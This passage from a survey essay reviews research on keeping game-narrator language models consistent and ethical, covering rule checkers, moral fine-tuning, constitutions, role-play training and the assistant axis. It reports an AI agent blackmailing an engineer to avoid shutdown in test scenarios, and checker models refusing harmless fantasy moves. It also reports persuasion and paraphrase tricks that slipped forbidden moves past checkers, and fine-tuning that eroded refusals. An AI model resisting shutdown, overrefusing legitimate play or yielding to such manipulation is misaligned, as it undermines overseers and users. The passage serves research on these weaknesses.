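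A simpler idea is to write a more detailed story plan into the instructions. *Changing the Narrative* (Verberne, 2026) tested this in conversations with a game character, using the model gpt-oss:120b and no separate program to track the story. Verberne wrote three stories with different numbers of events and objectives, expecting more events to give the model more to work with and make its dialogue more consistent.

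The number of events and objectives did not significantly affect the number of consistency errors. The story with more events seemed to produce more errors of one kind, but a follow-up study did not confirm this. The choice of instructions did affect how much the character remembered about its world. The result suggests that adding detail to a story plan won't by itself make a model consistent, though Verberne was not studying adversarial players.

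### Asking a second model to check the player

An operator can also give the rules to a second model whose only job is to check each move before the narrator sees it. *Large Language Models as RPG Game Masters* (Vanwichelen and Berlaimont, 2025) describes a fantasy game built this way. The second model, acting as an experience manager, receives a summary of the story, what the characters can see and rules such as "a door opens only for a player who has the key". It then accepts the move or refuses it with an explanation.

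The rules are still only instructions, and the player's text still reaches the model that has to apply them. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont tested whether players could get a forbidden move accepted by phrasing it persuasively. They started with moves that the rules clearly ruled out and rewrote them in eleven ways, including flattery, urgency, appeals to authority and false statements about the rules. Their measure, the influenceability index, is:

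index = (forbidden moves accepted ÷ attempts) × 100

| Model checking the moves | Influenceability index |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.6% |
| Mistral Small | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9% |

These rates are high when a player can keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten of them would get at least one forbidden move past Gemma 57% of the time and past Llama 92% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that refuses one move may well refuse similar ones.

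Llama was the largest of the four models and the easiest to persuade. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont suggest that large models may adapt too readily to small changes in wording. But the models came from four developers, so differences in training could equally explain the result.

Describing the same action in different words was the most effective approach overall, with success rates from 25% to 40%. This is a serious weakness for a check on meaning, because the action itself had not changed. Pleading almost never worked. The rankings of the approaches are less reliable than they look, because it isn't clear how many attempts some of the published rates are based on. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont say they sent ten prompts 20 times each for every approach, but rates such as 33.33% and 5.56% can't come from a whole number of successes out of 200 attempts.

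The index also doesn't measure how far a player could divert the story, because the narrator might still make a move fail after the checking model accepts it. *CriticaLLM*, a later paper on the same game, uses the same four models, so it gives no evidence about whether newer models are harder to persuade.

The check also refused at least one move from each of the nine people who tested the game, although most were playing honestly. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont say many of these refusals felt unwarranted. *CriticaLLM* views the same survey more favourably. In it, six of the nine testers called the refusals "rather" legitimate, and none gave an unqualified yes. Six also said the check was easy, or fairly easy, to get around.

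The checking model refused some actions because it applied real-world knowledge to a fantasy. It would not let a character shoot an arrow at a ghost, because ghosts have no physical body. In a *Star Wars* game, the narrator put a spaceship in a dungeon as an enemy, and the checking model refused every sword attack on it. Other refusals came from prejudice, as when the model stopped a female character from exploring a dungeon alone because she was a girl but allowed a male character to do so.

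Vanwichelen and Berlaimont recommend explaining the game's own logic more fully in the instructions and telling the model to ignore social opinions. They also suggest having the checking model offer an acceptable alternative whenever it refuses a move, but they did not have time to build this.

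## Can a model learn ethical limits from stories?

Anything else in the model's input, including the player's latest line, can weaken the effect of an instruction. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it affects every turn, even if the written rules drop out of the context window. The hope is that the model will learn the limit and no longer need a reminder or an outside check.

A few harmless sample stories can't show this, because the model may only have learned to avoid the word "hurt". Three tests are more informative, and a model can pass one and fail the others:

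- Unseen cases: after training on scenes in which adults hit children, the narrator model should also keep the page boy out of the burning hayloft.
- Deliberate pressure: it should still keep him out after a player has spent 50 turns steering the story toward the fire.
- Later fine-tuning: if the operator then trains the model on medieval chronicles to improve its period prose, the limit should remain.

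### A comic strip as training material

*Goofus & Gallant* is an American comic strip that began in 1946 and teaches children how to behave. Goofus does the wrong thing and Gallant does the right thing, so every panel comes labelled as right or wrong behaviour. Researchers call behaviour normative if it conforms to what a society expects and non-normative if it doesn't. Non-normative behaviour includes both rudeness and murder.

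In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,387 captions from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a classifier could not get the answer from the names. Their best text classifier labelled 94% of the test captions correctly. A similar classifier scored only 73% on the smaller set of captions that came with pictures, although it had about four-fifths as many training examples. Al Nahian and colleagues don't explain why the gap is so large, which makes the 94% harder to rely on.

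Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, had already used an earlier classifier of this kind to train a model that writes. They chose the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and worked in five steps:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of stories, so that it wrote in their style.
2. They gave it sentences from the collection, and it wrote a next sentence for each.
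3. The classifier read each new sentence on its own and labelled it 1 if it was acceptable or 0 if it was non-normative.
4. A label of 0 added a penalty to the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce.
5. They adjusted the model's weights and repeated the process with the same opening sentences.

The ordinary loss for one word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the target word. If *L*(*s*) is the average of these losses over a sentence *s*, the full loss is:

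loss(*s*) = *L*(*s*) + *u*(*s*)

*u*(*s*) = *ρ* × *β* × (1 − *C*(*s*)) × *L*(*s*)

Here *u*(*s*) is the penalty, *C*(*s*) is the classifier's label and *ρ* sets the penalty's strength. The term *β* = 1 − 0.05*i* weakens the penalty with each round *i*. For an acceptable sentence, 1 − *C*(*s*) is zero, so only the ordinary loss remains. Suppose the average word loss is 3, *ρ* is 1 and training is in round 2. An acceptable sentence then has a loss of 3, and a non-normative one has a loss of 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7.

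Peng and colleagues kept the ordinary loss so that the model could not avoid the penalty by writing incoherent fragments. They describe only briefly how the penalty passes back through the model's word scores. The evidence that offending sentences become rarer comes from what the models wrote afterwards, since the formula alone doesn't show it.

The three collections of stories were short accounts of everyday life, plot ideas from a writers' handbook called *Plotto*, and plot summaries of science fiction. At least three crowd workers labelled each generated sentence, and the majority decided its label.

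| Stories | Non-normative before, by human judgement | After | Relative fall, human judgement | Relative fall, classifier | Sentences per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 58% | 23% | 61% | 59% | about 50 |
| *Plotto* plots | 73% | 53% | 27% | 27% | about 50 |
| Science fiction | 27% | 18% | 31% | 55% | 300 |

A standard measure of fluency hardly changed, so the models do not seem to have bought better manners with worse prose.

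The largest improvement came from a classifier that was not trained on the comic. Peng and colleagues found that the comic-trained classifier worked poorly on everyday stories, so they collected new labels and trained a separate classifier for them. For the other two collections, they trained the comic-trained classifier further on each kind of story. The comic is itself about everyday life, so the comic-trained classifier's poor performance on everyday stories is a bad sign for unseen cases.

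### When the classifier and human readers disagree

For science fiction, the classifier's count of non-normative sentences fell by 55%, but the human count fell by only 31%. This gap can mean the model has learned the classifier's mistakes, because training rewards any sentence the classifier accepts, including bad ones it misses. In the castle, the model might replace "the steward struck the boy" with "the boy never came down from the loft", which implies harm without stating it.

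The figures fit this explanation. Before the training, the classifier flagged more of the science fiction sentences than people did (35% compared with 27%). Afterwards, it flagged slightly fewer (16% compared with 18%). An operator who checked progress only with the classifier that supplied the reward would have overestimated the improvement.

Chance could also have contributed. The human figure, based on 300 sentences from each model, fell by about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. The two smaller sets have margins of about 18 points, so the 20-point fall for *Plotto* is barely distinguishable from no change. The 36-point fall for everyday stories is much less likely to be due to chance.

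Even a perfect score on this measure would not mean that a model applies the castle's third rule. The classifier reads one sentence at a time, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss behaviour that is wrong only in context. It also penalises wrongdoing in general, including the murder that the mystery is about. A model trained this way describes fewer bad deeds of every kind, but more than half of the *Plotto* sentences still described one.

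An operator also can't detect bad conduct by looking for gloomy writing. Peng and colleagues compared labels for norms with labels for positive or negative feeling on 600 science fiction sentences, half of them generated, and the two matched only 53% of the time. A story can describe a widow's grief when she has done nothing wrong, or show the steward cheerfully pouring the poison.

Peng and colleagues measured each model on the same kind of story it had trained on, so they tested it on new sentences but not on new kinds of case. They did not include an adversarial player or fine-tune the models afterwards. Their work shows that a reward can change how often a model describes bad behaviour, but not that the model has internalised a limit.

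### Text adventures with a conscience

Other researchers trained models to play stories rather than write them. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built a test from 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s game company. Over six months, students read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marked each place where something morally significant could happen.

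Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the player's character or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An act that has a bad side gets a label even if the circumstances might justify it.

The games often reward wrongdoing. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labeled immoral. A program trained to collect points will therefore learn some theft and violence.

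Hendrycks and colleagues added what they call an artificial conscience. A game-playing agent gives each possible action *a* in context *c* a value, *Q*(*c*, *a*), and tends to choose actions with high values. A second model, with training in short moral judgements, scores how immoral the action is. If the score passes a threshold, the agent uses a reduced value:

*Q*′(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − 10

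The deduction is large enough to rule the action out in practice. It cut the average immorality score, which adds up the severity of bad acts toward others, by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. (The paper's text gives 64%, but that figure doesn't match its tables.) The agent earned 3.64% of the games' available score with the conscience and 3.68% without it.

This agent relies on an outside check before every move, so it hasn't internalised any moral knowledge. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tried to put that knowledge into their agent, GALAD, before it began to play.

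GALAD uses a small language model to suggest actions, and that model learns from transcripts of other text games. Before the training, a model about a hundred times larger, Delphi, estimates how likely each action in the transcripts is to be bad in its context. The training loss for an action is then:

loss = *λ* × (1 − probability that the action is bad) × ordinary loss

The constant *λ* sets the overall scale. If Delphi gives an action a 90% chance of being bad, the action counts for a tenth as much as one it rates as certainly harmless. The small model therefore learns little from the bad examples and seldom suggests anything like them. GALAD runs without Delphi during play.

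Ammanabrolu and colleagues ran several agents on the Jiminy Cricket games. They scored harm without considering the severity of each act, so their scores are not comparable with the ones above.

| Agent | Harm score | Game completed | Harm per percentage point completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral training | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
| Artificial conscience | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
| Artificial conscience, more transcripts | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
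| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |

The paper's abstract reports a 25% reduction in harmful behaviour, measured as harm per unit of progress, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33. The harm score itself fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26. The third row shows a risk of learning from stories. When the agent with a conscience learned from more transcripts of human and expert play, it played slightly better but did considerably more harm.

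Good conduct barely reduced these agents' progress, but they completed very little of the games. The expert walkthroughs finished all 25 games and had an immorality score of 14.12 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, even though they left out most unnecessary wrongdoing. Some puzzles apparently require a bad act. An agent that stops after 4% of a game rarely reaches the scenes where a moral limit would block the plot.

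GALAD provides better evidence on unseen cases than Peng and colleagues' models, because its training transcripts excluded the games used for the test. It wasn't put to the other two tests. Nobody tried to persuade the agent to do anything, and the model that suggests its actions was no longer being trained when the agent began learning from the games' scores.

A more basic difficulty for an operator is that these methods limit an agent acting in a story, while a narrator has a different job. An agent can refuse to poison the wine, but the castle's narrator has to let the steward poison it and then describe the consequences. A narrator that applied GALAD's lesson too literally would not let anyone in the castle commit a crime. The method could suit a companion character who is supposed to be good.

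*TextQuests* (2025) tests current language models on the same 25 adventure games, using Hendrycks and colleagues' files and annotations. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) steers agents during play in another set of story games, so it too applies the ethical limit from outside the agent.

### The same act in a different scene

A label attached to a line of code stays the same regardless of what has happened in the story. Breaking into a house counts as bad in Jiminy Cricket whatever the reason. Labeled the same way, taking the tower key in the castle would count as theft even if the player took it to free a prisoner.

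Ammanabrolu and colleagues checked how much this matters by showing crowd workers 210 randomly chosen labelled moments, each with the 15 turns that led up to it. Five workers judged each moment.

| What the workers confirmed | Share of moments |
|---|---|
| The moment is morally significant | 81% |
| The act is good or bad, as labelled | 67% |
| The same, and it affects the person or people labelled | 50% |
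| The same, and it is as serious as labelled | 24% |

The more exactly a label describes an act, the less often people who know the context agree with it, so Ammanabrolu and colleagues dropped severity from their main results. Two workers gave the same verdict of good or bad 83% of the time, but their agreement was 0.30 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect.

A coarse label such as "bad" is therefore more reliable, but less useful to an operator who wants to allow a slap and exclude a maiming. Training on a severity scale that people confirm only a quarter of the time would teach the model a lot of noise.

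### Training on written principles

Large developers now start from a document that states the model's intended values. Anthropic published a long one in January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), and uses it in training. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the aim is for the model to reason about values in situations nobody anticipated, which is the first of the three tests. Anthropic warns that the model's output may not always follow the document.

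OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. According to thezvi's summary of the 2025 version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the ban on sexual content involving minors also covers reworking text that the user supplies, although the model may rework other sensitive material. This matters for interactive stories because players write half the text.

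Training for fiction has to teach what is allowed as well as what isn't, or the narrator will refuse even to mention poisoned wine. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a set of harmless training prompts that contain alarming words. One of the set's 18 types covers harmful themes that the user clearly presents as fiction. A classifier removes any prompt that is really harmful, so the model doesn't learn that calling something a story makes it acceptable.

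In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how a developer teaches principles. They placed Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 very similar scenes in which the AI always behaved well only lowered this to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

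Kutasov and colleagues found that training generalised better from conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on these conversations matched the best result from near-copies of the test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, although the AI itself never had to resist temptation in them.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, along with documents about the constitution. In one experiment, this combination cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They described a character's reasons and inner struggles as well as its actions, which would be hard to convey in a list of approved replies. The researchers don't know which features of the stories made the difference.

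*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also reports that documents teach values more robustly than example conversations do, though its comparison of the two methods isn't clean. This is far stronger evidence about unseen cases than anything from the comic strip. Its main weaknesses are that Anthropic tested its own models with its own measures and that the models acted as office assistants, not narrators.

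### When the model plays someone else

In a result that bears directly on games, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. They attribute this to the model treating the scene as the opening of a drama and falling back on what it learned about fictional AIs before its safety training, much of it from science fiction.

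A narrator model is in this position on every turn. It speaks as the steward, the cook and an unnamed game master, and almost never as the assistant its developer trained. Limits that depend on the assistant's identity could therefore be weaker in the castle story than in an ordinary conversation. Nobody has shown this for narrators, and Yi and colleagues found that models play villains too mildly, which suggests that much of the training carries over. Still, an operator should test a model in the roles it will play rather than rely on how it behaves as an assistant.

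### Pressure and later training

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) address the second test in *Constitutional adapters*. They trained small add-ons for a language model on artificial documents that reflect a constitution. The add-ons made the model better at resisting jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safety training, even though the documents contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests.

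The add-ons helped most in long conversations and against attacks spread over several turns, where they did better than written instructions. A long game with a persistent player involves both. An operator can also turn the strength of an add-on up or down, but turning it up makes the model less willing to help with harmless requests. In a game, the model could refuse more often to narrate a sword fight.

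The third test has produced the worst results. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through further training with rewards, but those rewards were for harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested training that pushed the model in the opposite direction.

Researchers took gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and retrain, and used documents, example answers and rewards to teach it a constitution of five rules, including one against helping with serious harm. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests in one particular disguise, and did the same with a copy that had not been taught the constitution.

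The copy's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The model with the constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps it gave harmful answers about as often as the copy. Continuing to reward it for following the constitution on some of the other requests limited its rate to 65%. Reminding the model of its constitution afterwards did not restore its refusals.

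The rule against harm may have had little to do with the delay, since a model whose constitution left out that rule showed about the same delay. The training also changed how the model reasoned. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model with the constitution argued that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the copy. An operator who reads such reasoning might mistake it for careful judgement.

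In the copy without a constitution, the new behaviour barely spread to harmful requests recast as a scene in a story. But an operator can't count on this, because a game's own rewards would apply to stories directly.

Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded rule-breaking, which no responsible operator would do. An operator might do a milder version by accident, such as by fine-tuning the narrator on villains' dialogue or rewarding it for whatever keeps players typing. Khursheed and colleagues review earlier studies with differing results on how well such training lasts, including one in which a small amount of conflicting data erased it. Repeating the ethical tests after every round of fine-tuning is a sensible precaution.

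The two studies varied reasons in different ways, which may be why they seem to conflict on whether reasons help. Khursheed and colleagues compared a constitution that gave no reasons with two that each included a short justification, and found little difference. One justification was that good behaviour serves American interests. Kutasov and colleagues varied how fully the AI in the examples reasoned about a dilemma. Reasons could also help a model recognise new cases without stopping it from learning to ignore those reasons when rewarded for doing so.

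### Whose norms does the model learn?

A comic strip for American children encodes the manners of one society, and a model that learns from it may treat them as universal. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect Western, and particularly American, mainstream ideas, and that they can't be sure the method would work as well with norms from elsewhere. They defend using the comic by pointing out that general sources of labelled behaviour are scarce. They also repeated the experiment with classifiers for toxic language and negative feeling, and both kinds of text became less common. This shows that the technique works with other labels, but a model trained on the comic would still learn American norms.

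Al Nahian and colleagues defend the comic as a source because its writers set out to teach social principles, whereas text from online forums carries the biases of whoever posts there. The researchers also used only strips from 1995 onwards, to stay closer to current norms. These are good reasons to prefer the comic to a forum, but they don't address the problem that a player in Lagos or Seoul may have been brought up with different manners.

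When Al Nahian and colleagues asked workers from English-speaking countries which principle each panel illustrated, the workers agreed only moderately, partly because the same principle meant different things to different people. The researchers then had GPT-4o choose the principles, which made the labels more consistent, as intended, but did not resolve the disagreement among people. Human reviewers accepted at least one of GPT-4o's two choices for 93% of a sample.

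Hendrycks and colleagues tried to avoid taking sides by marking an act if any of several ethical traditions would find it significant. The thinkers they cite for those traditions, from Aristotle to Kant and Peter Singer, are all Western. Hendrycks and colleagues say their labels are not absolute judgements, welcome alternatives and strongly advise against using the scheme in real products. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that the games, the labels and Delphi's training data skew heavily Western.

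The objection applies more strongly to some limits than to others. A general sense of good manners would be a poor guide to a story set in a castle in the 1300s, where a lord may strike a servant and nobody objects. The limit "No child comes to physical harm" is narrower. The operator has chosen it openly for a particular audience, and it doesn't depend on a theory of how everyone should behave.

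A written constitution makes the choice of norms easier to see and criticise, but someone still chooses them. Khursheed and colleagues included two arbitrary preferences in their constitution, one for six cheeses common in America and one for American companies. The original model had rarely shown either preference, but after training it almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

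## Can a model be trained to stay in its setting and character?

Role-play fine-tuning teaches a model to speak and act as a particular character. A developer who can teach a model specific preferences should also be able to teach it to talk like a steward in the 1300s. Mian and colleagues found that researchers who fine-tune models to play game characters mostly attach small trainable add-ons to a model that anyone can download.

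Besides matching the steward's voice, the model has to avoid showing knowledge the steward couldn't have, and it has to play a poisoner without becoming more willing to help a real one.

### What the training examples contain

For the steward, an operator could write three kinds of training example. Most would be scenes in his voice, where he scolds the cook or counts the candles. In others, a visitor would ask for the light switch, and he would ask what a switch is. A few would show him declining requests that don't fit his role, such as one for computer code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce his words in each scene, given the text before them.

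In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) produced examples like these automatically for nine figures, including Beethoven, Julius Caesar and Lord Voldemort. They had GPT-3.5 use Wikipedia pages to list scenes that probably happened in each period of the person's life, then write each one as a script with dialogue and the main character's private thoughts. Each character had about 1,600 scenes on average, or some 750,000 words. They then fine-tuned copies of LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on these scenes, which took about an hour per character on eight powerful graphics processors.

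Each character had a separate copy of the model, so that one character's knowledge would not leak into another's. A narrator model lacks this protection because it writes dialogue for both the steward, who knows about the poison, and the cook, who doesn't.

### Why the steward still knows about electricity

At best, role-play fine-tuning teaches the model not to show its knowledge of electricity when it speaks as the steward. The model learned about electricity from an enormous amount of text, and training on a thousand or so candlelit scenes does not erase that knowledge.

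Shao and colleagues, for example, interviewed their Beethoven character and asked him how to write a sorting program in Python. A version trained only on scenes from Beethoven's life answered the question. Another version was also trained on "protective scenes", in which someone keeps pressing the character about things outside his time and he reacts with confusion. This Beethoven said he didn't understand and asked for an explanation.

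Shao and colleagues report that fewer than 100 protective scenes per character were enough to teach characters to feign ignorance of things they should not know. In their tests, the characters also did this with new questions, and the extra scenes did not interfere with the rest of the performance. The evidence on new questions is encouraging, though it rests mainly on sample conversations and on scores from GPT-3.5.

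A character can also deny knowing something and then show that it does. When GPT-3.5 played Beethoven from a written description, it claimed never to have heard of Python, then compared composing music to arranging the elements in a sorting algorithm. The steward might similarly deny all knowledge of electricity and then recommend copper for the wires. A tester who checked only for the denial would count either response as a success.

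Shao and colleagues also consider such leaks a security risk, because they can give a hostile user access to everything the underlying model can do.

### A young wizard who knows his future wife

It is harder for a model to hold back knowledge from a later chapter of its character's own story than knowledge plainly foreign to the character, such as Python for Beethoven. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that only 57 of Shao and colleagues' 1,307 questions concerned the character's future, and that all 57 came from a different era or story.

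Ahn and colleagues wrote 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, and set each character at a specific point in the plot. For example, Harry Potter in his first year at school shouldn't know whom he will marry. His friend Ron saw him receive an invisibility cloak that Christmas, but Hermione wasn't there and shouldn't claim she was. Other questions contain a false premise, which the character should correct.

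A murder mystery depends on the same distinctions. If the cook describes a killing she didn't witness, the player can no longer work out who was in the room.

Ahn and colleagues tested several models on a sample of 600 questions. They told each model the moment in the story and instructed it not to mention anything later. GPT-4 Turbo judged each answer against a note of what the character should know. The table shows the share of answers consistent with their notes.

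| Model | Later events | Events the character missed | Events the character attended | Other past facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 33% | 91% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 75% | 90% | 59% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 74% | 90% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o with two extra checks | 95% | 84% | 83% | 69% | 82% |

Without the checks, even the best models failed more than half of the questions about later events. Their scores on events the character had attended show that they could recall the books well, but they didn't reliably keep later events out of their answers. Letting GPT-4 Turbo look up passages from the novels reduced its score on later events to 34%, since some of the passages came from later chapters. When Ahn and colleagues limited the lookup to earlier chapters, the model still scored only 50%.

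The two extra checks worked much better. Before the character answers, the same model identifies which book and chapter the question refers to. If that point is in the character's future, the system adds a hint not to answer or mention later events. Otherwise, the model checks whether the character was present, and if not, the system adds a different hint.

These checks make every answer slower and more expensive. They also sometimes wrongly mark a character as absent from a scene, which is why GPT-4o's score on attended events fell from 90% to 83%. Its personality score fell from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7, although Ahn and colleagues think the judge favoured characters who talked freely. Weak models also check poorly, so GPT-3.5's score on later events rose only from 29% to 48%.

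Ahn and colleagues did not fine-tune any characters, because their questions cover 219 moments and training a model for each would be impractical. An operator faces the same difficulty, since characters learn new things as the story goes on and nobody can retrain the model between turns. Fine-tuning therefore suits a constraint that never changes, such as the ban on electricity, but is poorly suited to tracking facts that do change, such as who has seen the key. The models in this test date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may be out of date, but retraining a model to keep up with the story remains impractical.

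### Drifting out of character

A model may also start in character and gradually drift out of it. An earlier study by Li and colleagues found that models stray noticeably from a persona in their instructions within a small number of turns, because their attention to those instructions weakens. Shao and colleagues tested their characters in 450 longer interviews, in which ChatGPT asked harsh questions and followed up on evasive answers. The fine-tuned characters were more stable than two models of the same size that had only a written description, and scored about as well overall as ChatGPT playing the same parts.

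A narrator can also drift away from the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this drift inside three downloadable models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

While a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each word, called activations. Lu and colleagues had each model answer 240 questions as 275 different characters and averaged the activations for each character. They did the same for the model's ordinary assistant answers. The assistant axis is the difference between the two:

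assistant axis = average for the assistant − average for the characters

A model's position on this axis shows how closely it resembles its usual assistant character. Roles like consultant and reviewer are near the assistant end, while ghost, bard and hermit are near the other.

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI. How close they were to the persona depended mostly on the user's latest message. Requests to write in a particular voice were among those that moved them furthest away.

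In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker involved in insider trading. It moved further from its assistant persona when the user asked about the broker's background, and closer to it when the user asked for practical explanations. After several explanations, it refused a harmful request in half of the repeated runs. It had complied with all the earlier harmful requests.

Players constantly ask a narrator for voices, backstories and atmosphere, so it may spend most of a game far from the assistant's end. Lu and colleagues tested whether that distance is dangerous, though not in a game. They gave each model a role and an innocent question, followed by a harmful request. The further the model's first answer was from the assistant's end, the more often its second answer was harmful.

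The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The role also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance is therefore a useful warning sign, but an operator can't rely on it to judge whether a particular character is safe.

### What learning a role does to safety

Lu and colleagues' models played their roles from instructions alone. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead trained the role into the model's weights, fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B separately on 95 characters. The original model refused 98% of the harmful requests in a standard test, while the 95 role-playing versions refused 75% on average.

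Safety fell most in the models trained to play villains. The model trained as Queen Catherine still refused 94% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Stephen Hawking refused 89%. The model trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 45%, and the one trained as the film killer Freddy Krueger refused 24%. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which even harmless training examples weakened a model's safety, so an operator can't rely on removing only the openly criminal lines from a villain's dialogue.

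Their remedy, SaRFT, first looks for training examples that are likely to do damage. It compares how probable the original model finds a reply *y* to a question *x* under three conditions: with no instructions (*P*<sub>0</sub>), with a description of the character (*P*<sub>role</sub>), and with that description plus instructions to behave unsafely (*P*<sub>unsafe</sub>). Each example gets two scores:

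role score = log(*P*<sub>role</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *P*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*))

unsafe score = log(*P*<sub>unsafe</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *P*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*))

SaRFT flags the example if the unsafe score is higher. Suppose the character description makes one of the steward's lines twice as probable, and the unsafe instructions make it three times as probable. The scores are 0.69 and 1.10, so SaRFT flags the line. It flagged 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's.

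The model then trains on the whole set, with an added penalty on the flagged examples:

loss = role-play loss + *λ* × drift on flagged examples

Drift here means how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. So the model can learn the steward's manner of speaking from all his lines, but must stay closer to its original behaviour on the risky lines.

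Zhao and colleagues tested SaRFT on ten roles with three small models. The role-play score is based on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a crude measure of acting.

| Model | Training | Role-play score | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | None | 21.5 | 95% | 79% |
| | Ordinary role-play | 26.6 | 73% | 46% |
| | SaRFT | 26.9 | 87% | 62% |
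| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 18.8 | 94% | 46% |
| | Ordinary role-play | 26.4 | 81% | 47% |
| | SaRFT | 26.3 | 92% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 19.9 | 98% | 30% |
| | Ordinary role-play | 28.6 | 91% | 36% |
| | SaRFT | 28.7 | 95% | 39% |

SaRFT kept the gain in role-play and restored between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals of direct requests. Qwen and Gemma resisted jailbreaks slightly better after ordinary role-play training, but Zhao and colleagues think this was because the models had become worse at understanding disguised requests. A more capable model might lose this benefit.

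When Zhao and colleagues applied SaRFT's penalty to randomly chosen examples, LLaMA refused 83% of harmful requests. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on some of the data, regardless of which examples were chosen. Random choice lowered the role-play score to 25.6, however, so selecting the examples helped preserve the character's voice as well as safety.

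### A poisoner who shouts

Models that keep their safety training can fail in the opposite way, by making villains unconvincing. Yi and colleagues give an example from a fantasy story in which a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange full of hints and probing remarks, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with open insults and physical threats.

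A steward written in that style would give himself away and spoil the mystery, and the scene would be more violent. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression. If so, a cautious model could turn a quiet poisoner into a character who threatens and hits people, which an operator with a young audience may like even less.

GLM-4.6 had the highest villain score of the 18 entries, at 2.96. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th with 2.48, although it ranks near the top of a general ranking of chat models. Letting models reason before they answered did not help, as the average villain score went from 2.59 to 2.57.

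One of Yi and colleagues' results doesn't fit the safety-training explanation. Among the ten most common character traits, loyalty lost the most points at every moral level, more than cruelty, selfishness or manipulation. Developers have no obvious reason to train models against loyalty. Models may therefore struggle with villains partly because they are generally weak at playing characters whose motives conflict.

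The scores also measure only how faithfully a model plays its role. GLM-4.6 may be better at telling fiction from real requests, or it may have looser limits.

### Holding the model near its default self

Lu and colleagues used the assistant axis to control models as well as to measure them. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis and pushes the model back whenever it falls below that point:

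*h*′ = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction of the axis, *h*·*v* is the model's position along it and *τ* is the minimum. Suppose *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5. If the model is at position 7, it is above the minimum, so the formula changes nothing. If it is at position 3, the formula adds 2 units in the assistant's direction, which moves it to 5.

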